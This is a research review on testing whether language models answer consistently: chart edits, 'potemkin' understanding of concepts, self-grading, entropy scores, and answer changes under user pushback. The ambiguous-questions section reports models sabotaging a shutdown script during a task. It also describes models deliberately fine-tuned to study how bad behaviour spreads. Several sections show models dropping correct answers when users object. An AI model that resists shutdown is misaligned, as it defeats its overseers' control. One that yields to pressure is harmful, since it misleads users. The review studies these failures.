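Six labels can be matched to six names in 720 ways, one of which is correct. Swapping A and B cannot expose a mismatch if those two labels are both correct or exchanged with each other, however the other four are arranged. This leaves 2 × 24 = 48 possibilities, including the correct one. Moving all the labels along leaves only six possibilities, the correct matching and the five that shift every label by the same number of places. With four labels, the two methods leave the same number of possibilities, and with three, the swap leaves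 fewer.

Khanbayov and Kurban applied both edits to each of 150 charts with six categories. The swap detected label errors in 8 cases (5.3%), and moving all the labels detected them in 66 (44.0%). Only the second method caught 60 of these cases, and only the swap caught two.

Their theory doesn't predict this eightfold improvement, though they present it as a close match because 48 is eight times 6. Those numbers count the errors that each edit misses, not the ones it catches. If all 719 possible mismatches were equally common, the swap would expose 93% of them and moving all the labels would expose 99%. The low rate for the swap suggests that real label errors are concentrated among the few it can't detect. The experiment is good evidence that moving all the labels is the better edit, but it doesn't show how often each edit would flag a correct answer.

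### Testing the method on models

For their main experiment, Khanbayov and Kurban generated charts of six types and tested three small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. They redrew each chart in eight other styles and made up to three edits to its data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 900 questions, about 70% of them correctly. In 97 cases, it gave a wrong answer that stayed mostly the same when the chart was redrawn. The data edits are meant to catch these errors.

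| Edit | Detection the theory predicts | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the values | high | 57 of 64 |
| Add a constant | high | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the largest item | partial | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | almost none | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range | none | 13 of 97 |

As Khanbayov and Kurban had predicted before running the test, the numerical edits exposed far more errors than the swap or the change of axis range. Their selection method partly explains the axis-range result, because they had chosen these errors for staying stable when only a chart's appearance changed.

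Few of the errors seem to have followed the simple patterns in the examples. If both numerical edits covered the same 64 answers, at least 41 answers failed both. An error that only multiplies the values would pass the first edit, and one that only adds to them would pass the second. The 41 errors may combine the two, or the model may misread each set of values with no fixed rule. Numerical edits would usually expose irregular errors too, so high detection rates don't prove that the errors are systematic.

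When each method was set to wrongly flag 14% of correct answers, the edits caught 54% of the stable errors. The model's probability for its own answer caught 26%, and disagreement among repeated answers caught 23%, though the last figure is based on only 39 errors. Of the 97 errors, 28 were not exposed by any edit. The score from the edits flagged all 37 stable errors on pie charts but only 1 of 30 on grouped bar charts.

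Khanbayov and Kurban also sorted 200 wrong answers from the three models by hand, regardless of whether the answers were stable. They classed 151 as numerical errors of the form *αa + β* and 49 as label errors. The edits detected 92.1% of the numerical errors and 29.8% of the label errors, which supports the main result and avoids the problem of how its errors were selected. But sorting the errors this way can't confirm that real misreadings follow the formula, because any single wrong number fits it. Reading 40 as 60, for example, could come from multiplying by 1.5, adding 20 or many combinations of the two.

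The pattern also varied between models. Swapping two labels exposed 6.5% of the stable errors from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but 52.5% of those from InternVL2-8B. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes each model makes. They point out that in earlier research on classification programs, relabeling caught the most faults and numerical edits were among the least effective. A test that works well on one model may therefore miss most of another's errors.

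Another complication is that two of the edits made the charts easier to read. Across the three models, accuracy was 4 to 8 points higher after adding a constant and 7 to 13 points higher after deleting the largest item. So a mismatch can mean that the model misread the original chart but read the easier one correctly. The mismatch still reveals an error, but the model made it on only one chart, whereas the theory assumes that the model repeats the error on both.

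### A pilot with real charts

The method needs the numbers behind a chart, which a reader of a published figure often doesn't have. In a pilot on ChartQA in August 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the data from real charts. This worked for 218 of the 230 charts with suitable questions. They then redrew each chart twice, once with the extracted values and once with those values doubled, and asked two larger models the same question about both versions.

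| Model | Correct answers | Inconsistent after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7% | 22.0% |

GPT-4o's two answers didn't match in almost half of the cases. Only 38.7% of its answers were wrong, so in at least 9% of cases it gave a correct answer that the test flagged as inconsistent, probably because the model had misread the doubled chart. The answers to a few questions, such as how many countries share a value, shouldn't double, but leaving these questions out changed the rates by less than 1.5 percentage points.

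Mistakes in the extracted data affect consistency less than accuracy, because both versions of a chart come from the same table. A model that reads a faulty chart perfectly could be marked wrong against the original answer, but its two readings would still agree. The redrawing may have made the task harder, since GPT-4o did badly on plain Matplotlib charts in 2024.

The pilot used only the doubling edit, so it could not detect a model that multiplies every value by the same factor. It also did not include any of the models that now score above 70% on Chartography. Reading plots more accurately should reduce the mismatches, but nobody has reported how often those models fail when the data are edited. Khanbayov and Kurban did not test scanned figures, and they warn against treating a high score as proof that an answer is correct.

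## Do models apply the concepts they can define?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could define 32 concepts, such as the haiku, and then use them. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right, but they misclassified about 27% of the examples and failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example.

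Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which are elaborate facades with nothing behind them. In this test, the model has to use facts it stated in its own definition, whereas in a chart test it gets them from the chart.

### One rhyme scheme and three answers

In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the missing end of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

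As with the bar chart, the contradiction comes from combining three commitments: lines one and three of an ABAB poem rhyme, the completed poem is ABAB, and "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft".

The formal definition of a potemkin starts with the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways and that their mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

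Exams rely on this regularity. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds for every interpretation *f* that a person could have:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who judges all the keystone texts correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it judges them all correctly but misjudges at least one other text. Each text it misjudges is a potemkin.

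| Text | Correct interpretation | A person who believes in 5-8-5 | A model with potemkin understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | valid | invalid | valid |
| A poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables | valid | invalid | invalid |
| A poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables | invalid | valid | invalid |

If the only mistake people made about haikus was thinking that the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, the definition in the first row would be a keystone by itself. The model in the last column also gets the definition right, but it rejects a real haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people do.

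### Defining a concept, then using it

The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL-72B. When a model defined a concept correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues scored the model on three tasks. It had to identify which examples were instances of the concept, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

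They report "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is double the share of wrong answers, because random guessing would get half of those questions wrong and they wanted 1 to stand for chance. About 27% of the classification answers were therefore wrong. The conference version gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates for the individual models average 0.55 there too.

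A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret. The post then mistakenly halves all three rates, although only the classification rate was doubled. In the detailed results, Gemini 2.0 Flash has a failure rate of 1.00 for generating examples in game theory, where it wrote at most one example for each of nine concepts. Halving that rate would mean that it failed 4.5 times out of nine, which is impossible.

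The table shows the share of wrong answers in each field, averaged over the seven models and with the doubling removed.

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at classifying examples from game theory and worst at generating them, probably in part because the generation tasks added extra conditions. For example, a model might have to write a game with three options per player, no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to find numbers that work.

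The classification results for psychological biases have a different weakness. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a label counted as correct if at least two of three psychologists had chosen it. Whether a worried boyfriend's post shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgment, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

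The potemkin rate is also a poor measure of how a model's definitions relate to its other answers. Because 94% of the definitions were correct, leaving out the incorrect ones hardly changes the result, and the rate is close to an ordinary error rate on the three tasks. It would be about the same if a model's ability to define a concept were unrelated to its ability to use it.

Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that one correct definition may be too weak a test of understanding. A student may be able to state the quadratic formula, for instance, but not use it. The researchers therefore simulated stricter tests, in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly, and measured how often a model that passed would get ten more right. In the conference version, this share rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples.

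They call the improvement modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time would meet that standard only 35% of the time. A model with the seven models' average accuracy of about 73% would meet it 4% of the time. The actual rate was much higher, at 19%, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in certain concepts and that the models could use others reliably.

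### Judging its own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a mistaken but stable idea of it, like a person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. If a model's idea is stable, its judgments should match what it was asked to write, even if the idea is wrong.

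The result, called an incoherence score, is also doubled, so 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance. The last two columns show the actual share of mismatches.

| Model | Incoherence score | Mismatches, all concepts | Mismatches, game theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 8% |
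| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.13 | 6.5% | 3% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.19 | 9.5% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 44% |

The average score is 0.22, which corresponds to mismatches on 11% of examples. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for more than 60% of those mismatches, and the other seven models average only 5 or 6%.

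Mancoridis and colleagues interpret the mismatches as evidence that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. A mismatch shows that no single interpretation *f* fits both answers, because the model produced a text as an example and then judged that it wasn't one. But a mismatch can also come from a mistake in writing the example. A model asked to write a game with a particular equilibrium may get one payoff wrong and later correctly judge that the game doesn't have that equilibrium. Its answers then conflict even though it applied the correct concept of an equilibrium both times.

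Agreement doesn't prove understanding either. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory task that required an example meeting extra conditions, yet it disagreed with only 8% of its own game theory examples. Either examples without extra conditions were much easier to write, or the model made the same mistakes when writing and judging.

### Two forerunners from 2023

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) had already compared the answers models produce with the answers they accept. In its opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

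A model could get a perfect score by approving every answer, so in some tasks the researchers asked the model for both correct and incorrect answers. In others, they had it choose between two options in random order. Consistency by chance would be 50%. GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 79.1% and the open-weight model Alpaca-30B in 59.9%. GPT-4 was consistent in 95% of cases on factual questions, but in only 52% when deciding which of two conflicting instructions a text followed.

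Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on the answers it had both generated and approved, without labels showing which were correct. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, while its accuracy as a judge rose by only 6.3%. Most of the gain in consistency therefore didn't come from more accurate judging.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) made the broader claim that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They predicted that if a person and a model are equally good at generating answers to a task, the person will be clearly better at understanding those answers. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list, and on 7 this was true of both models. When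 choosing between summaries of news articles, GPT-4 picked the right one every time if the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong.

West and colleagues also questioned the models about their own texts. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The most important comparison is with people answering questions about their own writing, but the researchers assumed near-perfect scores for them instead of measuring them. The idea of a keystone relies on a similar assumption about people.

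### The automated "lower bound"

The last experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues extends self-grading beyond the 32 concepts, using questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models. When a model answers a question correctly, it has to write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. It also writes a version of each answer that contains a subtle error. In separate queries, the model then grades all the answers. It should grade the original answers "correct" and the altered ones "incorrect", and any other grade counts as a potemkin.

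The average score was 0.62, which is again double the share of grades that differed from the expected ones (31%). Scores ranged from 0.36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either error shows that the model misunderstands the concept. The test doesn't count wrong answers that the model accepts, so the true rate should be higher.

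That argument treats every error as a misunderstanding. In the paper's own illustration, Claude correctly identifies second cousins in a multiple-choice question. It then writes a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answers that the two people are third cousins. In the grading step, it rejects this answer, which was correct. The brothers' children were first cousins, their grandchildren second cousins and their great-grandchildren third cousins. The grader may have misunderstood what a second cousin is, or it may have lost count of the generations.

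The grading instructions are another source of disagreement because they require the model to accept an answer only if it is "completely correct", including the reasoning. A model that follows them can reject a right answer because of a gap in the explanation without misunderstanding the concept.

The planted errors are a bigger problem, because the argument for a lower bound covers only ordinary answers that the model rejects. If the model fails to plant a real error and the grader correctly accepts the answer, the test still counts a potemkin. The published score also combines both kinds of answer, so a model that overlooks subtle mistakes can get the same score as one that often contradicts itself. If there are equal numbers of each kind, a model that accepts all its ordinary answers but misses 62% of the planted errors will score 0.62, and so will a model that catches every planted error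 but rejects 62% of its ordinary answers.

Some later evidence suggests that grading errors can reflect more than carelessness. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 checked logical proofs and sometimes accepted steps that misapplied a rule. In at least one case, the same mistake was treated differently in two proofs. The paper compares this to a teacher whose standards change from one exam to the next, and argues that such a teacher has no stable understanding of the rules. Strict instructions alone wouldn't cause this inconsistency, but random variation between answers might.

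*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) gives a clearer example from poker, in which models wrote down a rule and the relevant numbers before each decision. In one hand, an agent based on Claude Haiku wrote that it should raise if its chance of winning exceeded a threshold. The chance was 0.42 and the threshold about 0.22, but the agent didn't raise, because it considered the hand of "marginal strength". An arithmetic error can't explain this decision, since the agent had the rule and the numbers. Errors like this made up 33.4% of Haiku's mistakes, but only 8.4% of those in a comparison case.

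### Why o3-mini scores 0.03 and 0.66

On its own examples, o3-mini had the best score of the nine models, 0.03, but it scored 0.66 in the automated test. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that models trained to reason before answering were more coherent than similar models without that training, but their potemkin rates were no better. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 for incoherence and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.13, but in the automated test DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.38.

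The tasks differ enough to explain much of this. In the first test, a model can choose the most obvious example or non-example it knows and then has to recognize it. In the automated test, the model has to write questions that probe understanding, answer them in full, and then catch errors that it tried to make subtle. A model could easily tell a haiku from a limerick and still miss a small error in an explanation of contract law.

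Models that did well on one score did not tend to do well on the other, as they should if both scores measured the same grasp of concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second worst on its own examples and best in the automated test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was third best on its own examples and worst in the automated test. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.36. Nine models are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but the results don't support treating 0.62 as confirmation of the other experiments.

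### Does a definition prove understanding in people?

The claim that potemkins are foreign to human thinking depends on what people can do, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test any people on the tasks. They chose examples of mistakes that they judged a person who understood the concept would not make. In one, GPT-4o correctly explains that two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. Then, given a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gives a length for the missing side that is outside the possible range, which is between 5 and 9.

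*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* calls the assumption about people obviously wrong, because students memorize definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. The post still predicts that people would fail less often than the models, but says the study would have been better if it had measured the human failure rate.

Psychology gives the objection some support. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about investment, draws on Anderson's 1983 theory that people turn factual knowledge into skill through practice. On that theory, a person can know a definition long before they can use it reliably. One version of the potemkin paper says that defining a haiku is enough to give confidence that a person understands it, while the conference version also asks for a few examples.

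If some people can define a concept but not apply it, the definition is not a keystone, and a model that fails in the same way doesn't have potemkin understanding in the formal sense. The model is still wrong, but its errors aren't evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways people can't. It seems quite possible that some people can define Pareto optimality but not apply it, since students often learn the definition by heart. It is much harder to believe that someone who can define rhyme would think "out" rhymes with "soft".

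Models may also be less reliable at defining terms than the 94.2% suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when someone used a term in the wrong context, but sometimes rejected correct definitions.

### Newer models

The closest work to a replication is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which shares an author with the original study. It tested ten models on 491 concepts, asking them to produce something with a given property and then judge whether the result had that property. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. The paper also links higher agreement between the two steps to more medical mistakes.

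In these results, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The average was 0.89 for valid examples of a concept and 0.67 for invalid ones. These average to an incoherence score of 0.22 on the 2025 study's scale, the same as before. The match is partly a coincidence, since the concepts and most of the models are different, but the result gives no sign that the problem had disappeared.

Scores differed widely between models. GPT-5 scored 0.96 on valid examples and 0.91 on invalid ones, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 and 0.74, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44, the latter worse than chance. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, scored almost perfectly on several of the new tests. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the concepts and the wording of the questions. Mancoridis and Hitzig caution that they haven't fully separated consistency from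 a tendency to say yes, which would raise a model's score whenever the consistent reply is to confirm that it did what it was asked.

In one of their tests, saying yes doesn't raise a model's score. A model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 0.20 and GPT-5.2 0.13, all within the margin of error of chance. The models may have chosen the wrong option or accidentally left a correct answer among the others.

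None of these tests requires the model to define the concept first. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) comes closer to the original experiment by comparing the strategies that two small models described with what they did in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 37 of 135 cases but carried one out in only 1. The newer GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy about as often, in 36 cases, but carried one out in 20.

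*KLEAR* (2026) separates knowledge from application more cleanly. It tests eight models on Korean questions at three levels. All three levels require the same knowledge, but it gets harder to apply at each level. For the three Korean models, failures to apply the knowledge rose from 37.3% of all failures at the easiest level to 76.9% at the hardest. Putting the necessary knowledge into the prompt brought seven of the eight models to at least 83% at the middle level, but scores at the hardest level still ranged from 63% to 94%. Adding an explanation of how to apply the knowledge raised every model's score at the hardest level by 3 to 15 points.

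## What can a consistency score get wrong?

A consistency score can count two answers as a contradiction when the difference between them is justified. This happens mostly because of badly chosen questions and the way testers treat changed answers. A model can also get a perfect score by being wrong in the same way every time. This error is harder to avoid, because consistent wrong answers score the same as consistent right ones.

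### Ambiguous questions and matters of indifference

Answers may differ because a question has more than one reasonable reading. Graham and colleagues discuss a case in which models had to solve some problems and also allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The sabotage largely disappeared once the models were told that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. They had probably interpreted the unclear instructions in different ways.

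A model that consistently has no preference between the answers can also look inconsistent if it is forced to choose. For example, some researchers have asked models which of two countries' citizens they would save. A model that favors neither country still has to name one, and its choice may depend on something trivial. When a later study added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

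For their October 2026 test, Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes by keeping the 175 questions short and choosing ones that are high-stakes or have a clearly desirable answer. In one, someone asks whether it's okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail back the rest. In another, someone who has had four beers wants to drive home. Answers could be any length, so they could include a statement that the question was unclear, and giving that answer every time counted as one position.

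Claude Opus 4.8 sorted each model's 20 replies to a question into groups, separating two replies only if nobody could sincerely mean both. The score is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of replies in group k. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy H gives an effective number of positions, and rare positions add little to it.

| How the 20 replies divide | H | Effective positions |
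|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.69 | 2 |

The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, had an average H of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Even though the questions were chosen to avoid disagreement, at least two of a model's 20 replies contradicted each other on 6% to 29% of the questions, depending on the model.

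Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow material. Researchers build such models to study how bad behavior spreads. These versions scored much worse. One trained to write insecure code had an H of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another was trained on facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It sometimes identified itself as Hitler, but was just as likely to give his name when the user asked "Who am I?"

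The insecure-code model also lost 16 points on a test of grade-school math, so its contradictions may partly reflect lost ability. The Hitler model lost no points on that test. Graham and colleagues tried mixing an equal amount of ordinary material into the training data only for the models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, and it restored normal consistency in those models.

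These models' poor scores show that the method detects contradictions when they are common. But the researchers decided which questions should have stable answers, and they acknowledge that their choices overlap with what companies train standard models to be firm about. In a smaller experiment, they asked 20 factual questions under three framings, including a promise of a tip and a threat. Every standard model's position stayed the same on at least 17 of the 20. That extends the result to changes of context, but they didn't ask related questions in either experiment.

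### A score that rises when answers improve

A badly designed formula can raise a false alarm even when the questions are sound. Graham and colleagues found this problem in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues, which reports that models become less coherent as they get larger and reason for longer. Its score divides a model's error into a steady part and a random part, and "incoherence" is the random part's share of the total. For one multiple-choice question, the score is approximately

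incoherence ≈ share of replies that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ share of replies that are wrong

If the usual answer is right, every reply that differs from it is wrong. The share of replies that differ from the usual answer then equals the share that are wrong, so the score is 1, however rarely the model gives a wrong answer. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented examples with nine replies each.

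| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

The models in the top two rows give equally repeatable answers, but the one that is usually right gets the worst possible score. A model that splits its answers evenly among the three options scores better.

The problem remains when the score covers a whole benchmark. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, a weak model differs from its usual answer 200 times and is wrong 500 times. Its score is 200/500, or 0.4. A stronger model differs from its usual answer 50 times and is wrong 60 times, so its score is 50/60, or 0.83. The stronger model appears about twice as incoherent, even though it differs from its usual answer a quarter as often.

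Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data for three families of open-weight models, using the hardest fifth of MMLU questions. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less coherent than the smallest by the original score. But the largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest by four other measures, including how often two replies disagree. Accuracy can therefore distort a consistency score in either direction. It usually makes better models look more consistent, as in the earlier sections, but here it made them look less consistent.

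### When a user objects

A model may also change its answer because a user has questioned it. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this mainly on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Whenever it answered correctly, they replied "Are you sure?", told it they disagreed, or suggested a wrong answer. "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy by 44 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 32 on questions about whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips.

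ChatGPT first answered 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, but when asked "Are you sure?", it abandoned about two thirds of those correct answers. If it had picked yes or no at random the second time, it would have abandoned about half. It seems to have treated the question as a sign that its answer was wrong.

*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 with eight kinds of challenge, including insults, appeals to expertise and the claim that most people disagree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most correct first answers (85%, compared with 78% for GPT-4o), but GPT-4o held on to its answers better. Its accuracy averaged 71% over the rounds of challenges, compared with 63% for Claude. When the instructions set up a friendly conversation, GPT-4o's average fell to 64%.

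Li and colleagues say that a model should ideally correct its wrong answers and keep its right ones. But like Xie and colleagues, they examined only cases where the first answer was right, so every change counts as a failure. A model that always repeated its first answer, whatever the user said, would get a perfect score on both tests even though it would never correct a mistake.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) challenged right and wrong answers alike, repeating "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns. With "Think again", the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on math word problems fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. Accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points when the original question was simply repeated, so most of the decline came from the challenges. GPT-4o was steadier,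 falling from 89.5% to 84.1% on general-knowledge questions when each turn combined "You are wrong" with a reworded question.

On a set of very hard questions, however, challenges *raised* the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano by about 2 points, from around 10%. He and colleagues suspect that the model was switching answers at random, and their mathematical model shows how random switching could produce both results. Let *aᵢ* be the accuracy at turn *i*, *p* the probability that the model abandons a right answer, and *q* the probability that it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Then

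aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ(1 − p) + (1 − aᵢ)q

If a model abandons a share *p* of its right answers at each challenge and corrects a share *q* of its wrong ones, its accuracy eventually settles at *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*), wherever it started. With *p* at 20% and *q* at 10%, it settles at 33%. If the model starts at 40% accuracy, one challenge lowers it to 38%, but if it starts at 10%, accuracy rises to 17%. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so a change in accuracy doesn't show whether it reconsidered its answers sensibly.

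### Why changing an answer can be reasonable

People are more likely to object to a wrong answer than to a right one, so an objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A model that is 70% sure of its answer should become much less sure after an objection:

(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%

A model that starts out 95% sure of its answer should still be 76% sure after the objection, and keep its answer. In the tests, the objection is scripted and comes whether the answer is right or wrong, so it carries no information. The model cannot detect this, and its caution might be appropriate with real users. But repeating the same objection nine times adds little new evidence, so a change is harder to justify on the ninth turn than on the first.

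On this account, a good model gives up its uncertain answers and keeps the ones it has strong grounds for. Li and colleagues found some evidence that GPT-4o could do this better than it did by default. When they added its estimated confidence in each earlier answer to the conversation, its average accuracy under challenge rose from 71.3% to 74.8%. A more informative test would also compare how often a model abandons wrong answers with how often it abandons right ones.

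A model can change its answer without contradicting itself, for example by retracting the first answer as a misreading of a chart. A score that counts both answers will record a contradiction that the model has already resolved. Tests that challenge a model's answers measure how easily it changes them, which is useful to know but different from whether its answers are consistent with each other.

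### When stable answers are more often right

Agreement between answers is some evidence that they are correct. Wu and colleagues reported this in August 2026 for 26 models and six benchmarks. They put an irrelevant sentence before a question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. For 16 of the models, they collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Answers were more likely to be correct when the distribution changed less.

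The table shows how well two measures separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 16 models. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Agreement when the question is repeated | Stability when an irrelevant sentence is added |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Long factual answers | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Writing code | 0.812 | 0.847 |
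| Short factual answers | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| High school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

Adding a sentence worked better than repetition on all six benchmarks, but neither was much better than chance on statistics. A likely reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that the models gave stable but mostly wrong answers to a cluster of the statistics questions, which suggests a shared misconception. On such questions, stability makes wrong answers look reliable. Similarly, redrawing a chart in different styles doesn't expose a model's error if it misreads every version the same way.

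### When the most repeatable model is not the most accurate

A July 2026 audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), seems to contradict this finding. Ding analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family. Each model answered each question 50 times, and Ding recorded what share of the answers matched the most common one. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition.

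On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% agreement on average, compared with 82%), but its most common answer was right slightly less often. The table separates questions on which at least 80% of a model's answers agreed from the rest. Accuracy on the rest is calculated from the other figures.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
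| Accuracy on those questions | 64% | 52% |
| Accuracy with less agreement | about 32% | about 35% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 52% | 48% |

Within each model, high agreement suggests that an answer is correct. GPT-4.1 mini was right about twice as often when its answers agreed as when they didn't, and GPT-4.1 about one and a half times as often. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Ding tested, though the rank correlations were modest, at 0.20 to 0.59.

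This relationship does not hold between the models. Out of every 100 questions, each model was right with high agreement on about 40. GPT-4.1 was wrong with high agreement on about 37, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1 mini, so its extra agreement came almost entirely from questions it got wrong. If someone had accepted GPT-4.1's answers whenever at least 80% of them agreed, 48% of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

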